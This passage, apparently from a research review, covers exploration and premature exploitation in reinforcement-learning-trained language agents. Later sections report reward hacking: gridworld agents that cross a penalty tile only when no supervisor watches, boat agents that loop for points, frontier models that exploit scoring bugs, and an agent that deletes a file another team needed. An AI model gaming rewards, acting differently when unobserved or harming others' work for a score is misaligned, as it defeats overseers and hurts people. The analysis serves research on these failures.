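The model also learns nothing from a group in which every run gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, all eight runs fail in 66% of groups. The model therefore often learns nothing from hard tasks, where exploration would help most.

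### Entropy collapse

Researchers track how varied a model's output is during training by measuring its entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition. At each step, the model assigns a probability π(a) to every token a, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The entropy of that step is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

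Policy entropy is the average of H over the tokens in the model's responses to a set of prompts. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has a 99% chance, the entropy is 0.06.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a substantial fall in average entropy during training, to a very low level, and attributes it mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which reinforcing the runs that score well concentrates probability on them, so later runs vary less and there are fewer alternatives to reinforce. In one search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.7% to about 1.3%.

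A finished agent with low entropy may therefore still explore enough, and one with high entropy may just be describing the same plan in many different words. The behavior of trained agents is more informative than their entropy.

### Rewarding only success

Ye and colleagues trained two small open models in their three text simulations, with task success as the only reward. Average success rose from 24.9% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 73.9% for Qwen3-4B. But when the team gave the trained models no task and asked them to explore, the models discovered less than they had before training. Coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

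Much of this drop came from models stopping sooner. Qwen2.5-7B explored for about 50 steps on average before the training and about 9 after. In one bedroom, a model trained only on tasks looked around once and declared it was done.

This is weak evidence about exploration during a task, because a model rewarded only for finishing tasks may have nothing to do when there is no task. The effect also varied. In the household simulation, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell only slightly, from 35.5% to 32.8%, and the model took more steps than before.

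The team then alternated task runs with exploration runs in a ratio of five to one. The reward in the exploration runs was coverage, so GRPO reinforced the runs that discovered more than their group's average. The table gives average task success when the agent started the task immediately and when it could explore first.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, at once | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, at once | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
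|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Alternating | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

A chance to explore first helped models with exploration training but not those trained only on tasks. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for coverage, never for finishing a task, doubled its success. One likely reason is that the coverage list includes working commands, so the model learned how to operate the simulation.

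Too much exploration training lowered task success because it replaced practice at the tasks. For Qwen3-4B in the household environment, the success rate was 84.6% after training on task runs only, 90.5% with five task runs for every exploration run, and 60.9% with ten exploration runs for every task run.

Exploration training also changed how agents failed. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% for the model trained only on tasks and 24.9% for the one with alternating training. The first model recovered from none of its errors and the second from 20.1%. In one failed run, a task-trained agent had to cool a mug in the fridge but was not standing next to the fridge. It repeated the same useless command until it ran out of steps, although walking to the fridge would have solved the problem.

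These figures support the claim that exploration training reduces repetition, but they don't show that task training caused the repetition, because Ye and colleagues give no such figures for the untrained model. The two trained models may also have failed at different tasks.

### Letting later attempts count

The coverage reward requires a list of everything there is to discover, which designers rarely have outside a simulation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, avoided this by giving the agent up to three attempts at each task and letting success in a later attempt count towards earlier ones. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, the training credits the first attempt with

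G₁ = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃.

With γ at 0.6, the team's usual setting, a failed first attempt that leads to success on the second receives a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training would give that first attempt no reward, no matter how much the agent learned from it.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B succeeded within one, two and three attempts, after this training and after the best ordinary method the team tested. In MineSweeper the agent has to find hidden mines, in Webshop it shops on a simulated website, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid.

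| Task and training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, across attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, across attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, across attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent lost some success on the first attempt but gained much more on later ones, which helps an agent that has three attempts but hurts one that has only one.

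Some of the gain must come from trying a different plan after a failure, because the agent also improved in Sokoban, which has no hidden information to discover. The agent also wrote a note to itself after each failed attempt, and the training rewarded notes that helped the next attempt. The agent did better with only these notes in its context than with both the notes and the full records (80.5% against 74.4% in MineSweeper), which fits the earlier evidence that the form of a record matters.

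Jiang and colleagues also compared whole sequences of actions. The untrained model's runs varied most. Ordinary training made them much more alike, while training across attempts preserved more of the variety. Variety alone was not enough for success, since the untrained model rarely succeeded at the three tasks in the table.

### Does training add anything new?

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics and programming problems, reinforcement learning improved the model's score when k was small, but the original model caught up when k was large.

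Training can make a model more successful on single attempts while shrinking the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 5% to 60%. Over 64 attempts the gain is small, because the untrained model already had a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. If the same training lowers the single-attempt chance on another problem from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it in 64 attempts falls from 73% to 6%.

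In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are different because they can use one result to decide what to look up next. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), also limits each attempt to T rounds of interaction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest test questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

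With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 81. The GRPO model solved five questions that the untrained model missed and missed one that it solved. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved 73. Reinforcement learning also kept the searches varied. Over the 64 attempts, the untrained model used an average of 40 different sequences of queries per question, the GRPO model 46, and the imitating model 15.

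The evidence that GRPO increased the number of questions the agent could solve is weak. If each of the six questions whose result changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. At a checkpoint 150 steps earlier, the trained model solved 78 questions, one more than the untrained model. On single attempts, it did slightly worse than the untrained model (33.5% against 36.3%). The evidence that GRPO did better than imitation is stronger, because the GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved only one that the GRPO model missed.

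Zhai and colleagues also tried a small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other run in the batch had retrieved. This model solved 78 questions, which suggests that a novelty bonus isn't necessary, but the comparison is unfair because a technical problem stopped its training at step 700 of 1,000.

The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. Zhai and colleagues think the training made useful strategies more common without adding many new ones. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 5% per attempt, the problem will usually appear newly solvable in a test with 64 attempts. With 5,000 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly have solved it too. Whether a strategy is new or was just rare before training matters less to someone who can make only a few attempts.

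Strategies that never appear in training remain a problem on either view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning have no correct run to reinforce. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) addresses this by having the model write a strategy before it acts. The method makes the strategy text more random than the rest and asks for strategies unlike earlier ones. The paper reports progress on tasks that the untrained model failed even after many attempts.

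### Continuing after a wrong answer

Another way to get a successful run is to keep the agent from quitting. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with models that answer questions about tiny details in large images by zooming in on parts of them. Giving up or answering too early accounted for 75.1% of failures by Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.4% of failures by Gemma4-E4B. Only answering too early is premature exploitation as defined here, and these figures do not separate it from giving up.

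Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on hard problems from 42.5% to 50.0% and then stalled. In the first 50 training steps, 38% of the groups of runs contained only wrong answers, so the model learned nothing from them about how to find the right one. The reward also included a bonus for solving problems in fewer turns, which may have favoured short searches.

In the new training, a wrong answer does not end the run. The program deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps the record of earlier zooms. It inserts a sentence saying that the evidence is not yet decisive and forces the model to zoom in again. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of budget. Between 18% and 29% of runs that began with a wrong answer succeeded, and the share of groups in which every run was wrong fell from 38% to 23%. The training reinforces successful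 searches, discourages the wrong early answers, and teaches the model to judge whether to accept an answer or try again.

Accuracy on hard problems rose to 66.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 50.0% after ordinary training, and to 40.6% for Gemma4-E4B, compared with 27.4%. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B extra fresh attempts during training, without its earlier zooms, produced 59.4%, so much of the gain may come from extra chances to succeed. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to take more turns at test time raised its accuracy on hard problems only slightly, to 52.8%, and did not improve overall accuracy.

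The model also searched differently. According to a language model that judged the transcripts, the share of runs with premature stopping was 14 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and the share with systematic inspection of several regions was 29 points higher. Ordinary training had itself reduced premature stopping by about 5 points.

Part of this persistence comes from the harness. At test time, it prompts the model to judge whether to accept each answer and forces another search if the model favours a retry. When Sarch and colleagues did not train the model to make this judgement, accuracy on hard problems was still 64.2%, but overall accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.6%. Knowing when to stop therefore seems to matter most on the easier problems.

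### Learning from bandit algorithms

Reinforcement learning can increase exploration without a bonus for it when the game rewards exploring. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models on bandit games of 50 rounds, where finding a good arm early raises later rewards. In games with ten arms, the share of arms that the smallest model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12% higher than before training. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's.

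A model can also learn by imitating a good algorithm. In 2024, Nie and colleagues trained language models on recorded games played by an expert algorithm. The models improved, and the improvement carried over to bandits with different payoffs. Schmied and colleagues later used the same method to train models that matched UCB's regret.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what such models learn by training three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on games of 50 rounds and testing them on 64 games of 300 rounds with five arms. The first version imitated UCB's written calculations, the second learned from the payoffs, and the third earned a reward whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. Here, a suffix failure is a game in which the player never chooses the best arm after round 150.

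| Player | Average reward per round | Rounds on the best arm | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Imitating UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded by payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

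Chen and colleagues conclude that training made the models abandon exploration prematurely. This happened in some games, but the untrained model had the opposite fault. It kept choosing inferior arms, so it never locked in and earned much less. The trained models also did not clearly lock in more often than UCB, since the rates of 9.4% and 4.7% represent only six and three games out of 64.

The third version shows how a reward for imitation can still lead a model to explore too little. UCB makes the greedy choice in most rounds, especially late in a game, so a model imitating it can earn most of the reward by always choosing greedily. The team's UCB adds C√(ln t / n) to an arm's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has tried the arm. In its written reasoning, the model settled on a version that adds C√(ln(n + 1) / n) instead.

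In the model's formula, the bonus for a neglected arm never grows. With C at 0.5, an arm that the player tries twice and then ignores keeps a bonus of 0.37 for the rest of the game. Under the team's UCB, its bonus would rise to 0.70 after 50 rounds and 0.84 after 300, so UCB would eventually try it again. Games in training last 50 rounds, which leaves little time for this difference to matter.

Imitating the calculations had another weakness. A model trained on games with rewards of only 0 or 1 made arithmetic errors in games with negative rewards and then did not use its own results. A successor, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), trains models across several episodes, as Jiang and colleagues do. According to Sarch and colleagues, this teaches models to explore and adapt better in context.

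### When training teaches exploration

The experiments are consistent with the idea that training teaches exploration when the reward depends on what the agent finds out and the agent sometimes explores enough for training to reinforce it. A bandit game meets the first condition because early discoveries raise later rewards. Training setups that count later attempts or reward coverage also meet it. Forced retries help with the second condition by producing successful searches that the model would otherwise have cut short.

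Training on success alone is most likely to narrow exploration when the tasks resemble one another and a familiar plan usually works. The agent then loses little by skipping exploration, which may be the right choice in the training environment but becomes premature exploitation when the surroundings change. Ye and colleagues moved objects in the household, changed what some actions required, and added distracting objects. After these changes, the model trained only on tasks did much worse, while the performance of the model with alternating training fell the least when it could explore first.

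Training for success does not always narrow exploration, however. The question-answering agent kept its searches varied, perhaps because it had to use one finding to reach the next.

It is less clear how far learned exploration carries over to new tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of household chore that were absent from training. Training across attempts gave success rates of 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary training. But these chores took place in the same simulation as the training tasks, and the models trained on bandit problems were tested only on other bandit problems.

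Most of these experiments also trained open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller and weaker than the best current agents. Small models have more to learn about a simulation's basic commands, so exploration training may help them more. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without further training. Success training might narrow its behaviour less than a small model's, or its exploration might fall further because it starts higher. Testing this would require measuring a large model's exploration before and after the same training.

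## Whether it is reward hacking

An agent that sticks with the first plan that earns reward can look much like one that games its score, because both keep doing what is rewarded and neglect what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that this early lock-in causes reward hacking in the agents they trained. Testing that claim requires a definition of reward hacking that excludes ordinary poor performance.

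### Two scores that come apart

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. The agent receives the observed reward, which is for the height of that face, while the hidden reward, which only the designers have in mind, is for stacking the blocks.

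Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_observed(π) < J_observed(π′) and J_hidden(π) > J_hidden(π′).

An agent that switches from π to π′ then gains observed reward but loses hidden reward. Suppose a household wants its attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but rewards its robot only for the attic. The robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the household would prefer the two rooms. If the robot instead earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom, it can never earn more by switching to a set of rooms the household values less. A robot that stops after the attic then falls short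 on both observed and hidden reward, but this is not reward hacking.

This definition describes a pair of reward functions, not an agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every imperfect reward is hackable once policies may include random choices, so a hackable reward is not evidence that a particular agent hacked it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tests an agent by comparing it with a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. The agent counts as reward hacking only if the two rewards are correlated under the base policy and the agent earns less hidden reward than the base policy does.

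All of these definitions require two rewards that can disagree. A bandit task has only one, because the experimenter scores the player by the payoffs the player receives. The greedy player who abandons the good arm after one unlucky draw loses 0.2 per round on that score, so this is premature exploitation but not reward hacking.

The table shows how early settling and hacking can combine when the rewards do differ. Whether exploitation counts as premature depends on observed reward, because that is all the agent receives. The table applies when enough rounds remain to make one trial of the other plan worthwhile.

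| Plan the agent keeps to | Untried plan | Premature exploitation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 observed, 0.5 hidden | 0.8 observed, 0.8 hidden | Yes | No |
| 0.7 observed, 0 hidden | 0.8 observed, 0.8 hidden | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 observed, 0 hidden | 0.5 observed, 0.5 hidden | No | Yes |
| 0.5 observed, 0.5 hidden | 0.8 observed, 0 hidden | Yes | Not unless the agent explores |

More exploration fixes reward hacking only if the agent settled on a loophole when doing the task honestly would have scored higher. To show that settling too early is the underlying cause of reward hacking, researchers would have to find such cases.

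### Three grid games

Çağatan and Zhao looked for them in text versions of nine small games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Leike, Martic and colleagues designed for an earlier generation of learning agents. The agent moves one cell at a time. It loses one point for each step and, in games with a goal cell, gains 50 for reaching it.

In *Absent Supervisor*, a short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer route goes around it. Stepping on the tile lowers the observed reward by 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. There is a 50% chance that the supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether it is. The hidden score drops by 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

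*Boat Race* takes place on a circular track. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The hidden score is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise steps. Leike and colleagues point out that the agent can exploit the reward by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile, which earns as many points as racing.

In *Island Navigation*, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the water, which would end the episode. The observed and hidden scores are the same.

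Çağatan and Zhao drew each grid in text characters and asked language models to pick a direction at each of up to 50 steps. The prompt contained the grid, the recent moves, the character that stood for the agent and the four possible directions. It mentioned no goal and showed no reward, because the team wanted the models to treat the games as new.

### Models as released

The table shows average scores over 100 episodes for four models without any training on the games.

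| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | −18.98 | −14.00 | 43.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 9.43 | 12.66 | 45.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | −19.94 | −9.06 | 45.16 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 24.07 | 48.42 | 45.45 |

Çağatan and Zhao see systematic specification gaming in Absent Supervisor, where every model's observed reward is well above its hidden reward. GPT-5-mini's gap is 14.7 points, or 49% of the 30-point penalty, so the model crossed the tile unsupervised in about 49% of all episodes, which is nearly every episode without a supervisor.

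However, the models also preferred the short route when the supervisor was present, which lowered their observed reward. The team estimates that always taking the long route would have earned about 40 points on both scores. GPT-5-mini gave up roughly 12 points of observed reward by crossing, which would not be expected of an agent trying to game that score. Any agent that ignored the supervisor would show the same gap of about 15 points. The prompt also showed no reward, so the models could not have learned which tiles gave it.

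The two Boat Race scores have different scales. Over 50 steps, stepping back and forth yields an observed reward of 25, because it earns 3 points every second step and loses 1 point per step. Racing yields the same observed reward and also earns a hidden score of 50. Çağatan and Zhao give the maximum observed reward as about 50, but that figure fits the original game's 100-step episodes. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and was close to perfect on both scores.

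GPT-5-mini is the team's main example of an exploit. In one episode, it moved back and forth between two cells from after step 36 until the end, even though its written reasoning noted the oscillation. But its observed reward averaged 9.43 over all episodes, far below the 25 points that a steady loop earns. Its average hidden score of 12.66 means it took about 13 more steps clockwise than anticlockwise, whereas a steady loop would score about zero. These averages suggest that GPT-5-mini races poorly and sometimes gets stuck, more than that it exploits the reward efficiently.

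Another of the nine games shows that scores are weak evidence of an agent's reasons. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and the designers want the agent to leave the shutdown mechanism alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27 but an observed reward of −1.64. Its transcripts showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

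Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the models didn't know what to do. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. Since the instruction improved both scores, not knowing the task is a better explanation of the earlier behaviour than reward hacking. The team describes that behaviour as a clear exploit, but an agent that loses 20 points of observed reward is not exploiting that reward.

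The team responds that the instructed model still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had worked out the task from the grid alone. Because this compares two different models, it shows that a stronger model can do the task without the instruction, but not that the weaker one was reward hacking.

### What training changed

The charge of reward hacking is more serious when a model is trained, because the observed reward then shapes it. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on observed reward alone. The scores after training are approximate.

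| Game and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 | 25 | −56.0 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | 40 | −62.5 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 | 22 | −23.1 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 | 22 | −28.7 | 0 |

The first row describes only two of the three training runs because the third stalled. The team also had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games before they fully converged. The smaller 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models ended with hidden scores near zero in Absent Supervisor and learned the same loop in Boat Race.

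In every row of Çağatan and Zhao's table, the hidden score rose from the baseline, which contradicts their claim that training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. Training widened the gap between the scores because observed reward rose faster. If the untrained model is the base policy, none of these results is reward hacking by the test of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the untrained model wanders until time runs out, which is unlikely to be what a designer intended. If the base policy is instead an agent that runs laps, the trained boats are reward hacking by the same test.

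The Boat Race result is therefore reward hacking in the usual sense, because the models earned 22 of a possible 25 points of observed reward without making progress around the track. But it is a weak example of premature exploitation, because switching to laps could have added only about 3 points. The team says that the models never tried laps before they settled on the loop. If so, settling early may have determined which of two equally rewarded habits they learned. Even with more exploration, the reward would not have favored laps.

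The team's explanation overlooks a difference between model sizes in Absent Supervisor. An agent that always crosses the tile earns 50 for the goal, loses 30 for the tile and loses a point per step, so its hidden score cannot exceed 20. The 7-billion-parameter model's hidden score of about 10 is consistent with always crossing the tile. Always taking the long route would have improved both of its scores, so early lock-in is a reasonable diagnosis here.

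The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score of about 25 is too high for an agent that always crosses, so it must have taken the long route in many episodes. The gap of about 15 points between its two scores implies that it still crossed in nearly every episode without a supervisor. Taking the long route only under supervision is the policy that earns the most observed reward.

Çağatan and Zhao say that their agents lock in before discovering the safe alternative. But the 14-billion-parameter model had evidently discovered it, and used it only when the penalty applied. So the clearest reward hacking in Absent Supervisor came from the model that had explored more successfully.

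### Why the remedies did not work

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to break the lock-in. One was GiGPO, a training method that assigns credit or blame to single steps by comparing actions taken from the same position in different runs. It made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.

For Absent Supervisor, the team also wrote a prompt that asked the model to consider unvisited areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but it settled on the short route once it found it. Extending the history in the prompt from 2 steps to 10 did not help either. The team also tried adding a reward for entropy, but a small bonus left the lock-in unchanged, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

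The team concludes that reward hacking resists standard remedies for poor exploration. For Absent Supervisor and Boat Race, a simpler reading is that poor exploration did not cause the hacking. An agent that knew everything about Absent Supervisor would still cross the tile whenever it was unsupervised, because that earns more observed reward. Similarly, finer credit assignment would not teach an agent to prefer the laps to the loop in Boat Race, because both earn the same reward.

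The original experiments support this reading. Leike and colleagues trained two agents from scratch, with no knowledge of language. One of them, Rainbow, started by moving entirely at random, and its share of random moves fell to 1% over 900,000 steps. Both agents learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent and to move back and forth in Boat Race. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the language model's initial competence closes off alternatives, but agents with no such competence and a great deal of random exploration ended up with the same behaviour.

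The designer could distinguish the two explanations by adding a bonus to Boat Race for each completed lap, so that racing earned clearly more observed reward than looping. Agents that kept looping would be exploiting prematurely, while those that switched to laps would have been following the reward all along.

### Locking in without a loophole

Island Navigation is better evidence of early lock-in because its two scores are the same. After training, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters still walked into the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, since both end the episode.

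The scoring then reinforced the mistake. Suppose that three of four runs end in the water after 3, 4 and 5 steps, and the fourth wanders for all 50 steps. Their scores are −3, −4, −5 and −50, with an average of −15.5. The three short runs score above average, so training makes ending in the water quickly more likely and wandering less likely. Reaching the goal is worth about 45 points, but the model cannot learn this from runs that never reach it.

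The habit seems to have started before the training. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored −2.1, which means its episodes typically ended after about two steps. After training, one run with this model reached the goal reliably, but the result did not hold across runs. The game is not especially hard, since the four larger models in the earlier test nearly solved it without training. GRPO also does not always lock in when the scores coincide, since training worked well at all four model sizes in a game about finding a way around lava.

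This is premature exploitation by the training process. The agents settled on a plan that was poor by both the designer's standard and their own reward, so they were not hacking the reward. The failure of finer credit and the entropy bonus is more informative here than in the other two games, because the reward favoured the alternative. The team reports results for the exploration prompt only in Absent Supervisor, although Island Navigation is where one would expect such a prompt to help.

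### Loopholes that take exploration to find

Some loopholes are obvious, like the single arrow tile in Boat Race, but others are hard to find. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but found that it could hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution like this, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to what the designer intended.

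An agent that settles on a plan early can be safer by accident, because it may never find a loophole in its reward. Suppose an honest plan earns 0.5 points per round in both observed reward and hidden reward, which tracks what the designer wants. An undiscovered loophole earns 0.8 observed points per round and no hidden ones. Over ten rounds, an agent that never looks beyond the honest plan earns 5 points on both measures. An agent that finds the loophole in the first round and keeps using it earns 8 observed points and no hidden ones. The first agent exploits prematurely if judged by observed reward, but its designer is better off.

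Something similar can happen during training. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the hidden reward first rises with the observed reward, then collapses while the observed reward keeps rising. Stopping the search early would have preserved the better behaviour. So uncertainty bonuses and rewards for coverage could increase reward hacking wherever the main reward is flawed, even if they fix premature exploitation.

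An agent that finds a loophole may not use it. For example, the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested with simulated apps rarely ran the command that revealed the full solution.

### Cheating by frontier agents

Recent cheating by strong models does not look like a failure to think of alternatives. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task. METR found that the models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the task. These findings do not show whether the models tried an honest solution first, or for how long.

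Figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), support the same conclusion. The reward hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. In Boat Race, by contrast, a plain statement of the goal improved both scores, as one would expect if the model had lacked information.

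*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores its work) rewards. A reward-seeker and a model trying to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

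The method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy learns from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learns the reverse. Both then get a coding task they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

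Early settling cannot explain that difference, because an agent that had fixed on finishing the task would break the promise about equally often under both beliefs. The late version instead responded strongly to information about its reward. However, it received that information through further training, so the same model might still stick with a poor plan within a single run. The experiment also did not measure how many alternatives a model considered.

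Cheating also varies greatly between current models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary agent tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

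Measured rates of cheating depend on how well the evaluators detect it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for actions that break the rules or go beyond the permitted scope of a task. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

A cheating rate is also a poor measure of exploration. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It may have acted on too little information, without checking who needed the file, or it may have checked and knowingly put the score ahead of the other team's work. The damage is the same either way, but more exploration would have helped only in the first case.

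None of these studies measured cheating and exploration in the same agents on the same tasks. Çağatan and Zhao come closest, but they report only scores and sample episodes, not how many routes each agent tried. Results from separate tests give only hints about how the two are related. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test and a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so one model can explore well and cheat little. Better training in general could explain both.

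A suitable experiment would use tasks with both a known loophole and an honest solution that earns a higher observed reward. Researchers would record what each agent tried before it cheated, then repeat the runs with a list of untried approaches in the prompt. If agents cheated less, that would suggest some had taken the loophole because they stopped looking too soon.

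## Whether it is a capability gap or a specification problem

Reward hacking leaves many cases unexplained, because an agent can settle too early without gaining anything from a loophole. Two other common diagnoses are a *capability gap*, where the agent pursues the intended aim but cannot do what it requires, and a *specification problem*, where the instruction or the training reward omits or misstates something the designer wanted.

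An agent may know the aim and be able to explore as well as the aim requires, but still stop early unless something in the prompt, the harness or its training makes it continue. This fourth possibility, a *default habit*, is neither a capability gap nor a specification problem.

An agent's actions alone don't show whether it is unable to explore well or is able but doesn't. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models reply to people in crisis, points out that a model's output is the same whether it omits something or is unable to produce it. One way to tell the difference is to add a cue that doesn't do any of the work for the agent, such as "consider other causes before you answer". If the agent then explores well, it already had the ability. If it explores well only when software lists the untried options or calculates the uncertainty, it probably can't do that step itself. A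 cue that names the right option can't serve as a test, because it leaves the agent nothing to explore.

### What each diagnosis predicts

The table shows how changing one thing should affect an agent that settles too early. The last column gives earlier results for comparison.

| Change | Capability gap | Specification problem | Default habit | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal and horizon | No improvement | Improvement, if either was missing | Little change | Çağatan and Zhao raised both Boat Race scores by stating the goal; the models that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested knew the goal and budget but settled early |
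| Requesting exploration | More variety at most, poorly aimed | Improvement | Improvement | Park and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's success from 63% to 80%; Akke and colleagues found no detectable change in novelty |
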